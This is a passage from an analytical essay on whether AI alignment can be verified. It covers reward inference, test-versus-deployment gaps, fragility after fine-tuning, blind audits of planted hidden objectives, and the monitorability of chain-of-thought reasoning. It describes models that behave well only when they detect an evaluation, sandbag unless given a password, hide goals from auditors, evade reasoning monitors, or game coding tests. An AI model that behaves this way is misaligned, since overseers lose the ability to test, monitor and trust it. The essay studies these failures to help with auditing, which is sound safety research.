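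So some reward function always gives the assistant at least half the maximum possible regret. Whatever a policy gains under *R* it loses under −*R*, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and one of them must be at least half that gap. If the best and worst ways to treat the smoker are 100 points apart, a policy exactly in the middle loses 50 points whether he wants health or illness, and any other policy loses more than 50 in one of the two cases.

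### Why simplicity does not help

The last four rows look absurd. When an absurd theory fits the data, scientists usually reject it in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Any pair that fits has to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum because they add only a line or two of code to the policy. The weak-will account is a good deal longer, because it has to separate the smoker's wishes from his lapses in every situation and specify how strong each craving is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts the price that people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for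 wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include details like that. The observer can't simply infer these biases from the behaviour, since people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Judgements differ between cultures, and some people change their own after hearing an argument.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd accounts over the sensible one. The weak part of this argument is the claim that any sensible account must be much longer. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity could not settle whether the smoker wants health or illness, because the reversed account is only two minus signs longer than the original in any reasonable programming language.

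The paper also discusses some repairs. Penalising long running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

### A contest between realistic candidates

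An engineer might answer that nobody would seriously propose such accounts, and that data could decide between a few reasonable ones. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a problem of this kind, though it concerned how vision models represent pictures rather than what anyone values.

In one study, researchers fitted 20 models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted each model by using a linear transformation to stretch and mix its internal features, then set the noise so that its simulated answers varied about as much as people's do. One model at a time then generated a set of answers, and the researchers refitted all 20 models to those answers and checked which predicted new ones best.

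Even with 4.2 million triplets of pictures to learn from, the model that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80% of the time. Guessing would give 5%, so the answers did carry a lot of information. But the candidates always included the right model, which nobody could guarantee for theories of human values, and the errors favoured some models over others. Avitan and Golan attribute much of the problem to the fitted transformation, which let wrong models match the data more closely. An observer who fits a planner along with a reward function gives each candidate a similar freedom. The 80% figure doesn't carry over to rewards, but it is a good reason not to assume that the candidate that predicts best is right.

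### Watching the agent in more situations

Amin and Singh reply that an observer can watch an agent in more than one environment. If a woman always orders tea, the observer can take tea off the menu and see what she orders instead. They prove that an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states can recover an optimal agent's reward function, up to its units, using a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically. The all-zero function still fits, but they exclude it by definition. They also show that if the experimenter has to choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

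This resolves Ng and Russell's ambiguity but not Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the man who wants health and his reversed twin would act alike in every environment anyone could build. The theorem also applies only to an agent that chooses perfectly, and it assigns rewards to states. The tutor's two reward functions assign them to steps, and changing the environment would not help distinguish them if the discount stayed the same.

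The method has practical limits with people, because a tester can't repeatedly change someone's circumstances to see whether he still smokes. AI systems are much better subjects, since a tester can easily put copies of the same model through thousands of situations. But evidence is mixed on whether language models' choices consistently follow a single reward function, and a model that recognises an experiment may behave differently in it.

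### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger, and hope to flatter him by losing. People could find out which by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only by assuming that she plays sensibly to get what she wants.

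Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which values are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't supply. Since people often agree about one another's motives, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions. An auditor could write some down. For the smoker, she might assume that a wish he repeats calmly and spends money on is a better guide than what he does during a craving. Under that assumption, the weak-will account is more plausible than the other five. Critics could object, perhaps because smokers say what their doctors like to hear, and she could defend the assumption or give it up. For people, I expect this reply to succeed in familiar cases and to leave real disputes in hard ones. Any resulting claim is conditional on the assumption. It also covers only what the smoker wants,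 and getting what he wants may not make his life go well.

A wrong assumption about people's rationality can also hide harm. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they like the product. An observer who treats every choice as rational will count purchases caused by manipulation as evidence of what people like, much as flattery produced favourable ratings for the GPT-4o update.

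The assumptions are harder to defend for AI systems. People learned to read motives by dealing with other people, and nobody has comparable grounds for deciding which of a language model's outputs are lapses. When the smoker says he wants to quit, listeners can rely on what people usually mean by those words, but training can lead a model to say it wants to help, whatever else that training has led it to do.

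### When prediction is enough

Some purposes don't require knowing an agent's values. All six accounts of the smoker predict the same purchases, so a shopkeeper deciding how many packs to order can use any of them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that if the aim is to imitate a skilled driver, the inferred reward function doesn't have to match her real motives. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contrasts imitation with generalising to new tasks, which takes more than mimicking behaviour in the old ones.

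This reply helps more with AI systems than with people. Under Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment, someone who knew an assistant's entire policy could judge it against the human's reward function without determining what the assistant values. They would still need to know what the human values, because that is the standard of comparison. An assistant that only predicts what the smoker will do has no basis for choosing between patches and cheaper cigarettes.

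In practice, reviewers have a record of only part of an assistant's policy. The tutor's two reward functions agree on every logged session at a discount of 0.9, but a reviewer could not tell from those sessions what the program would do at 0.4.

### Is there anything more to find?

The argument so far assumes that the smoker has one true set of values, which his behaviour fails to reveal. Interpretivist philosophers question this. They hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of it, so the best interpretation leaves no further fact to discover. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must be charitable, treating people as largely rational and largely right about the world. David Lewis set out similar constraints, but allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about a person, not only his behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires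 if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does.

The principle of charity rules out absurd interpretations, such as that a smoker wants illness and always pursues the opposite of what he wants, even if they fit the behaviour. Davidson also addressed the trivial ambiguities by comparing rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways to state the same temperature. But charity is itself a normative assumption. Interpretivists accept that behaviour does not fix values without such a principle, though they deny that this is a defect in the evidence.

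For people, Dennett's view is a good reply to the degenerate decompositions, but a less satisfying one to the dispute over whether a smoker is weak-willed or content to smoke. If both interpretations are equally good, Dennett would say that no deeper fact decides between them, but an assistant still has to act on one of them.

On the interpretivist view, an AI system's values are those that best fit everything it is disposed to do, including in situations that no log contains, so a finite record is still too little to determine them. Some models' choices may also fit no single set of values well, as the inconsistencies that Ajayi and colleagues measured suggest. An interpretivist would conclude that such a model has no definite values where its choices conflict. In those areas, the question of whether it pursues the right ends would have no answer, and a reviewer could only ask what it does.

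## Why passing a test may show only how a system behaves under test

A reviewer who asks only what a system does still has to observe it somewhere, often in a test. Suppose one driver always keeps to the speed limit and another slows down only where she can see a camera. Neither driver's camera records show any speeding, and more records would not tell them apart, because every record comes from a place with a camera.

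Santos-Grueiro, who treats verification as a question of identifiability, argues that tests of AI systems can have the same weakness. An evaluation regime is the whole arrangement under which a tester observes a system, and it determines which interactions the tester sees. A system can show evaluation awareness by responding to cues as simple as a safety notice in the system prompt or the format of the questions, without representing the fact that someone is testing it. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests on current models.

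### The theorem

A "hypothesis" here is an account of how the system would behave in every situation, tested or not. Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions.

- The tester observes behaviour in a finite set of interactions, and other interactions are possible.
- Under some of the hypotheses, the system's behaviour depends on a cue that is correlated with the test.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test and disagree somewhere outside it.

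He concludes that no behavioural test under that regime can determine which of those two hypotheses is true.

A test produces a record, such as three questions and three replies. The probability of that record is the chance of each question multiplied by the chance of each reply, given the conversation so far and the cues present. The questions come from the tester, so their chances are the same under both hypotheses. The chances of the replies are also the same, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior during the test. Any given record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses. A rule for telling the two systems apart can use only the record, so it will return the verdict "aligned" equally often for both. Repeating the test a million times only produces a million draws from the same distribution.

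Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must each cross a grid containing deadly lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In deployment, meaning ordinary use, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava. The other also tries to minimise its steps, so it takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. He ran 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting and recorded how often it failed.

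| Agent | Failures under test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only where guardrails are dense | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Under test, the dangerous agent fails eight times and the other agent nine, so the dangerous agent looks marginally better. In deployment, the dangerous agent fails 48,381 times and the other 24. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, so the simulation shows how the problem works but gives no evidence of how common it is.

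### How much the theorem establishes

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that two hypotheses agree under test and disagree elsewhere, which is already close to its conclusion. The proof doesn't require a system to recognize that it is being tested. It also applies to a system that answers every tested question well and one untested question badly, without responding to any cue. This doesn't refute the theorem, which Santos-Grueiro calls illustrative and conditional, but the theorem leaves open whether any real system behaves differently when it detects a test.

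A random sample can bound the failure rate in a pool of conversations only because the sampled conversations are like the others. If a system recognizes signs of a test (evaluation awareness) and responds to them, the tested conversations differ from the rest, even if the tester covers every subject users will raise.

Even if testing cannot identify which hypothesis is true, there may be other reasons to think one more likely. Someone who knew how a system was built might think a hidden switch very unlikely, perhaps because a policy without one is simpler. Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a switch with few resources, and he deliberately produced one. His result shows that these models can exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training aimed at something else would create a switch by accident.

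His demonstration is also narrow. It uses a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, that outputs the label "refuse" when the system prompt describes the setting as an evaluation and "comply" when it describes the setting as deployment. With the standard wording of the system prompt, the model chose the right label every time on user prompts it had not seen before. It never refused or carried out a real request, so the experiment did not test harmful conduct.

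Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements in 2,880 ways or combinations, and the rate of correct labels fell from 100% to 15.9%. He treats this fall as a measure of how far the model's choice of policy depends on the wording. But most of the fall came from lost output format, since the model produced neither label in 1,920 cases. It got 459 of the other 960 right, or 47.8%, and in all but one of those 960 it produced "refuse", whichever setting the prompt described, so the switch had largely stopped working. The model had learned to respond to particular wording, which is less than recognizing that it is being tested.

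### Fragile and strategic dependence

Suppose there is a sign showing the speed limit just before every speed camera. One driver slows down there because the sign reminds her of the limit, and another because she wants to avoid a fine. Their camera records are identical, and both speed on other roads. The first driver's good behaviour is fragile because it depends on the sign, which happens to accompany the test. The second driver's is strategic because being observed changes which action serves her goals.

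The lava example also includes a fragile agent, which has no competing objective but relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. The agent that takes shortcuts has the competing objective of saving steps, but Santos-Grueiro stresses that even this requires no human-like intent or self-awareness.

A system can pass its tests and still fail in conditions that the tests rarely include. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and then sell in a snowy region. If one test in a thousand involves snow, a tester who samples at random needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing any snow, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. With only 150 tests, she will probably see none. Srivastava proves that if the car either drives safely in snow or always crashes, no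 method of estimating the crash rate for the snowy region from those 150 tests can have an expected error below about 0.2 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fragile dependence can often be fixed because a tester who thinks of snow can test in snow. Srivastava also considers triggers that nobody would think of, scattered so that every query has the same small chance of hitting one. In the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers then gives the tester no advantage.

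With strategic dependence, the condition that brings out the bad behaviour is the absence of a test. In a recognisable test, this condition has probability zero, so no number of such tests will include it. Removing one cue may not help for long either, because a capable system could use another. A tester can still learn something by varying a suspected cue while keeping the task the same. If the lava agent starts to blunder in all directions without guardrails, it probably needed them to navigate. If it consistently finds shorter routes, some other objective is the better explanation. (A strategic system might recognise this experiment as well, so a good result would not rule strategy out.)

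### How information limits the difference

Santos-Grueiro also derives an upper limit on how far behaviour can differ between test and deployment:

$$V(P_{\text{test}}, P_{\text{use}}) \le \sqrt{2\,I}.$$

*V* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in testing and its probability in deployment. If *V* is 0.1 and a system gives dangerous advice in 1% of tests, it does so in at most 11% of comparable interactions in deployment. *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is in test or deployment. If the two are equally likely beforehand, as he assumes, *I* is about 0.69 nats for a system that knows for certain which one it is in.

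The limit holds because the system can respond to the regime only through what it observes, so its actions can't carry more information about the regime than its observations do. Actions whose distribution differed a lot between regimes would carry a lot of this information.

Nats are easier to grasp as the accuracy of a single yes-or-no cue, such as a phrase that appears more often in tests.

| How often the cue is right | Information (nats) | Limit on *V* |
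|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.18 |

If a cue is right 60% of the time, a system that behaves well only when the cue indicates a test will behave well in 60% of tests and 40% of deployment, a difference of exactly 0.2. At 0.5 nats or more, the formula sets no useful limit, because it gives 1 or more and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the guardrails in the lava example are the only cue, they carry about 0.22 nats. The formula then allows a difference of up to 0.66, and the actual difference in failure rates was 0.48.

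So if a system cannot tell a test from deployment, the test constrains what the system will do in deployment. With no information about the regime, both sides of the formula are zero, and a failure rate measured under test carries over to deployment. With a little information, the constraint on a system that never fails under test is tighter than the formula suggests. Each failure would then reveal the regime completely, which is worth 0.69 nats. If the system fails in a fraction *q* of deployment interactions, and these are half of all interactions, its failures carry at least 0.35*q* nats. At 0.005 nats, *q* can be at most about 1.4%, and at 0.02 nats, about 5.8%. Intuitively, a system with only a weak cue would sometimes mistake a test for deployment and fail under test.

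To guarantee fewer than one failure in a thousand by this reasoning, a developer would still need tests that give the system less than about 0.00035 nats of information about whether it is being tested, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this. In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls the quantity "generally intractable" for long interactions. He also warns that weak cues can add up over time. If a system sees 101 independent cues that are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

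The follow-up multiplies the limit on behaviour by the worst possible loss to get a limit on expected harm. If harm runs from 0 to 100 and the system has 0.02 nats, average harm should differ by at most 20 points between the two settings. The limit on harm holds only if the same action does the same harm in both settings. Deleting files in a sealed test environment does no harm, but deleting a customer's files may ruin her business, so the limit on behaviour is safer to use for AI agents.

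### Making tests harder to recognise

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A high-stakes task, for example, might make a model suspect that it is being tested even in deployment, while an artificial environment would raise suspicion only in the test. If the mix of tasks is the same in testing and deployment, suspicion caused by the tasks should arise about equally often in both, and the test remains representative. This fits the formula, in which a system's suspicion does no damage unless it predicts better than chance whether the system is being tested.

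Developers can use deployment records to get closer to the real mix of tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers compare their forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates found after release, and for one model they made the forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The conversations exclude business accounts and programming agents, among others, so the estimates best represent the remaining users. They also contain few rare emergencies, and the researchers still consider traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and for unlikely but serious risks. Tests of such situations are the hardest to disguise, because a model would seldom meet them in ordinary use.

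A developer can check whether tests are recognisable by counting how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that count in safety tests with the count in deployment. A large difference suggests that the model can recognise the tests, but a small one is weaker evidence that it can't, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

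Another approach is to train the system to rely less on the cues, leaving the test unchanged. In his follow-up, Santos-Grueiro tried this on two language models whose failures he had deliberately tied to a cue. The training could suppress the failures without measurably reducing performance on the task. In some cases, though, the cue could still be read from inside the model after the bad behaviour had gone. He concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder to sustain but can't guarantee its removal.

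### The next update

Even if a tester could overcome all of this and learn how a model responds to every possible input, she could not be sure how it would behave after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited querying of a fixed model cannot certify its behaviour after one more update.

Under one definition, a model is aligned if it never produces any of a specified set of forbidden outputs, such as usable instructions in reply to a question about making a bomb. Unlimited querying can verify this for the current model. But an update changes the model's weights, and models with different weights can produce the same outputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the error, so two models that produce the same outputs now may behave differently after the same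 update.

A network with two weights shows this. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other, so weights of 1 and 6 give the same output as weights of 2 and 3 for every input. Suppose both versions train for one step on a single example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 5. Both output 6, which is 1 too high. With a step size of 0.1, each weight falls by a tenth of the other weight.

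| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 0.4 and 5.9 | 2.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 1.7 and 2.8 | 4.76 |

Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two networks can agree on every input, yet after a single update step one stays aligned and the other produces a forbidden output. This can happen for any forbidden outputs and any update data, including entirely harmless data. No question put to the two networks before the update could have revealed that they would diverge. The formal proof covers a simple measure of error and an update to the last two layers, though they expect it to extend further.

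This result doesn't depend on evaluation awareness or on the tester having seen too little, so making tests resemble deployment would not help. But it again proves only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two language models, which scored about as well as the originals on tests of safety, honesty and privacy. After one training step on 32 ordinary examples, one fragile model's safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 9%, while the original's stayed at about 97%. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the fragile model's score fell only to 92%.

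They do not claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile. Their fragile language models also didn't behave exactly like the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might have distinguished them. They reply that a model could be made to pass any fixed set of test questions and stay fragile. That is a good reason not to rely on a public benchmark, but it doesn't show that fragility is common.

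A developer who controls every update can test each new version before releasing it. She can also apply a planned update to a copy and test that, though this requires permission to train the model, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box access. Neither method covers changes made after the developer's tests, as when a customer fine-tunes the model or the system keeps learning while people use it, so the test results then describe an earlier version than the one in use.

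## What evidence from inside a model can add

Two networks can have different weights but give the same output for every input, so someone can tell them apart by reading the weights but not by asking questions. Similarly, an engineer could have predicted which of the two lava agents would fail in deployment by tracing which inputs affected their choices, even though both did almost equally well in testing.

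If two systems act alike under test but differently elsewhere, their programs must differ somewhere, and their training may differ too. But almost any two models differ internally, and most of those differences don't affect anything people care about, so an examiner has to find the ones that do.

### What an examiner can look at

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. A high score on new text then suggests dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into "features", and researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features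 with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations to see whether its output changes.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, but it is also text that the model produces, and it may not show the computation behind an answer.

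Training data can reveal where a model's behaviour came from. In one experiment described below, researchers gave a model a hidden behaviour by training it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown that behaviour. An auditor who saw those documents would have found the behaviour quickly. It would be harder to find in ordinary training data, which is far larger and has no such documents planted in it.

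An examiner can also check how well the developer predicts the results of training. OpenAI did not foresee that its GPT-4o update would make the model so sycophantic, which is a reason to doubt that the company understood the effects of that training. If a developer's written predictions had been right over many training runs, there would be more reason to think it understood the next one.

### Blind auditing experiments

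Researchers can measure how much access to a model's internals helps by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access to the model searched for the objective, and three found it. One model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill, but the result shows that auditors can sometimes find an objective a model was trained to hide.

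In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

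| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Control over the opening words of replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's role, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model's continuations of raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent to use. The three most successful tools needed no access to activations, but they needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. These white-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four points on the models with the strongest training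 against confession.

The agent did poorly partly because it used the evidence badly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more with the same tools, so these results don't show that a model's internals contain little useful information.

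Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the agent was not penalised for its nine wrong guesses. An auditor who wants to verify alignment must also be able to recognise a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

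A second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models with transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The probes worked better than black-box methods and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team found the readings hard to trust.

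The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team's final score was two out of five, the same as it would have got by calling all five models sandbaggers without examining them.

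Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, because a model can be trained on the correct answers to test questions. Questions about a system's goals have no comparable set of known answers.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to faults that nobody planted. Taylor and colleagues point out that accidental faults may be easier to find than ones designed to fool auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves a small, readable trace, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with planted biases in clinical settings. It finds that black-box auditors succeeded more often with models whose outputs stated the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), and the pattern was similar when the auditor had white-box tools. High success rates may therefore partly reflect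 how often the models' outputs state the planted bias.

### What developers have found in recent models

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, has been useful evidence, but it may be getting less reliable. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI measures the "monitorability" of this reasoning. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

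OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. These tests show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about what it does otherwise. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text.

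OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of that improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. A count based only on the model's actions would help settle this. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

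Astra reportedly uses "looped" Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several experts also feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

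Anthropic has examined model activations for information missing from the written reasoning. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A log of the same actions would also be consistent with an innocent mistake. The difference affects how a developer should respond, because clearer instructions might prevent a mistake but would be less effective against an action the model already represents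 as a violation.

Internal evidence can also change how much confidence a good test result justifies. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in recent earlier models, an effect that the model's ordinary test scores could not have shown.

Behaviour still clearly affected Anthropic's overall verdict. On 1 September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent disclosure of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

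Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses training history as evidence. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company as "very unlikely", on four grounds. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and a review of the training the models actually received, make it only "somewhat unlikely". The four grounds together are stronger than any one of them, but they aren't independent, because a mistaken belief about how training works could weaken several at once. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about an earlier assessment, whose evaluators came largely from the same model family as the system they were judging.

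### Why the evidence may have to be partly behavioural

Suppose a deception probe fires more often when testers offer a model a fake chance to escape, but the model does nothing wrong. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this result probably wouldn't persuade people to take strong action, even if the method were well supported. The author thinks that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

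Interpreting evidence from inside a model can require observing the model's behaviour. A feature that researchers have named "strategic manipulation" may also be active when a model summarises a novel about a swindler. To show that the feature indicates manipulation by the model, they need to check that it predicts manipulative behaviour in new cases, or that such behaviour becomes rarer when they suppress the feature.

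One commenter on the essay replies that doctors act on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity even when a patient shows no outward signs. They can do this because earlier cases established what certain patterns mean. Internal evidence can therefore be used alone in a new case if earlier cases have linked it to outward events. With AI systems, that link would have to hold as models become more capable and their misconduct becomes harder for people to recognise. In the sandbagging game, a habit of using double negatives was enough to make the probes give wrong results.

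The essay's author reads Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as disagreeing and expecting definitive evidence of scheming to come mainly from analysis of a model's internal circuits. Another commenter suggests that researchers could use such analysis to work out where a model will misbehave, and then demonstrate it. AuditBench contains a modest example. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. Given features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. (Several other tools did better still.)

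This method is better suited to exposing a misaligned model than to clearing an aligned one. To clear a model, an auditor needs to know how often her probe stays silent when something is wrong. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned, and her probe misses 30% of misaligned models and falsely accuses 10% of aligned ones. If it stays silent, her suspicion should fall to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 3.6\%.$$

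That is useful evidence, but it depends on the 30% figure, which she can estimate only from models she already knows to be misaligned. If most of those have planted faults, the true figure for other models could be much higher.

### What no general procedure can decide

A mathematical proof of alignment would avoid these error rates. Some researchers argue, based on computer science, that such a proof is impossible even for an examiner who can read a system's entire program.

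Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program is aligned. Suppose also that alignment requires an acceptable reply to every request, so a program that never replies is misaligned. Given any program *M* and input *i*, we can write a new program that handles every request as follows.

1. It runs *M* on *i* and ignores the result.
2. It then replies exactly as some aligned assistant would.

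If *M* eventually stops, the new program is aligned, though slow. If *M* runs for ever, the new program never reaches the second step and never replies. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *M* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist. (If silence counts as aligned, the argument works with a misaligned assistant in the second step.)

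Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes, it doesn't rule out proving whether a particular function has the property. For example, we can prove that a program never recommends a wrong drug dose if it answers every request with "I can't help with that".

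*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties and make sure the systems always stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a tester could in principle check all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. For 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, that is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, too many to check in practice.

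Their simpler solution is a filter. Let *J*(*i*, *o*) be a "judge function" that returns 1 if *o* is an acceptable output for input *i* and 0 if it isn't. The system replaces any model output that *J* rejects with one that *J* accepts. As long as the model and *J* always stop, the combined system provably satisfies *J* for every input, regardless of the model's internals. An AI agent that calls a model in a loop might never stop, so it also needs a step limit.

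Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't extend to whatever the system becomes when it modifies itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will stay safe after its next modification. He accepts that one fixed structure can be verified at one instant, though the computation may be impossibly long. In his view, filters and rules that require a proof before each change all give up some generality, speed or exactness. Many developers might accept those losses. Like Rice's theorem, his result rules out a universal method, but a developer could still seek a proof for one version of one restricted system and repeat the work after each update.

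Any such proof needs a formal statement of what it guarantees. Melo and colleagues take the judge function as given and call defining it the main practical difficulty. A programmer could write a one-line judge function that checks whether a reply contains a particular password. A judge function that checks whether a reply serves the user's long-term flourishing would have to specify, among many other things, whether an assistant should help a smoker quit or help him find cheaper cigarettes. If the programmer used the user's approval as the judge function instead, a flattering assistant could satisfy it, and the proof would still be valid.

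## What long-term human flourishing would have to be measured as

People disagree about what makes a life go well, though they agree on what it means for a reply to contain a password. On one view, any claim to have verified that an assistant promotes long-term flourishing is therefore empty until somebody defines success.

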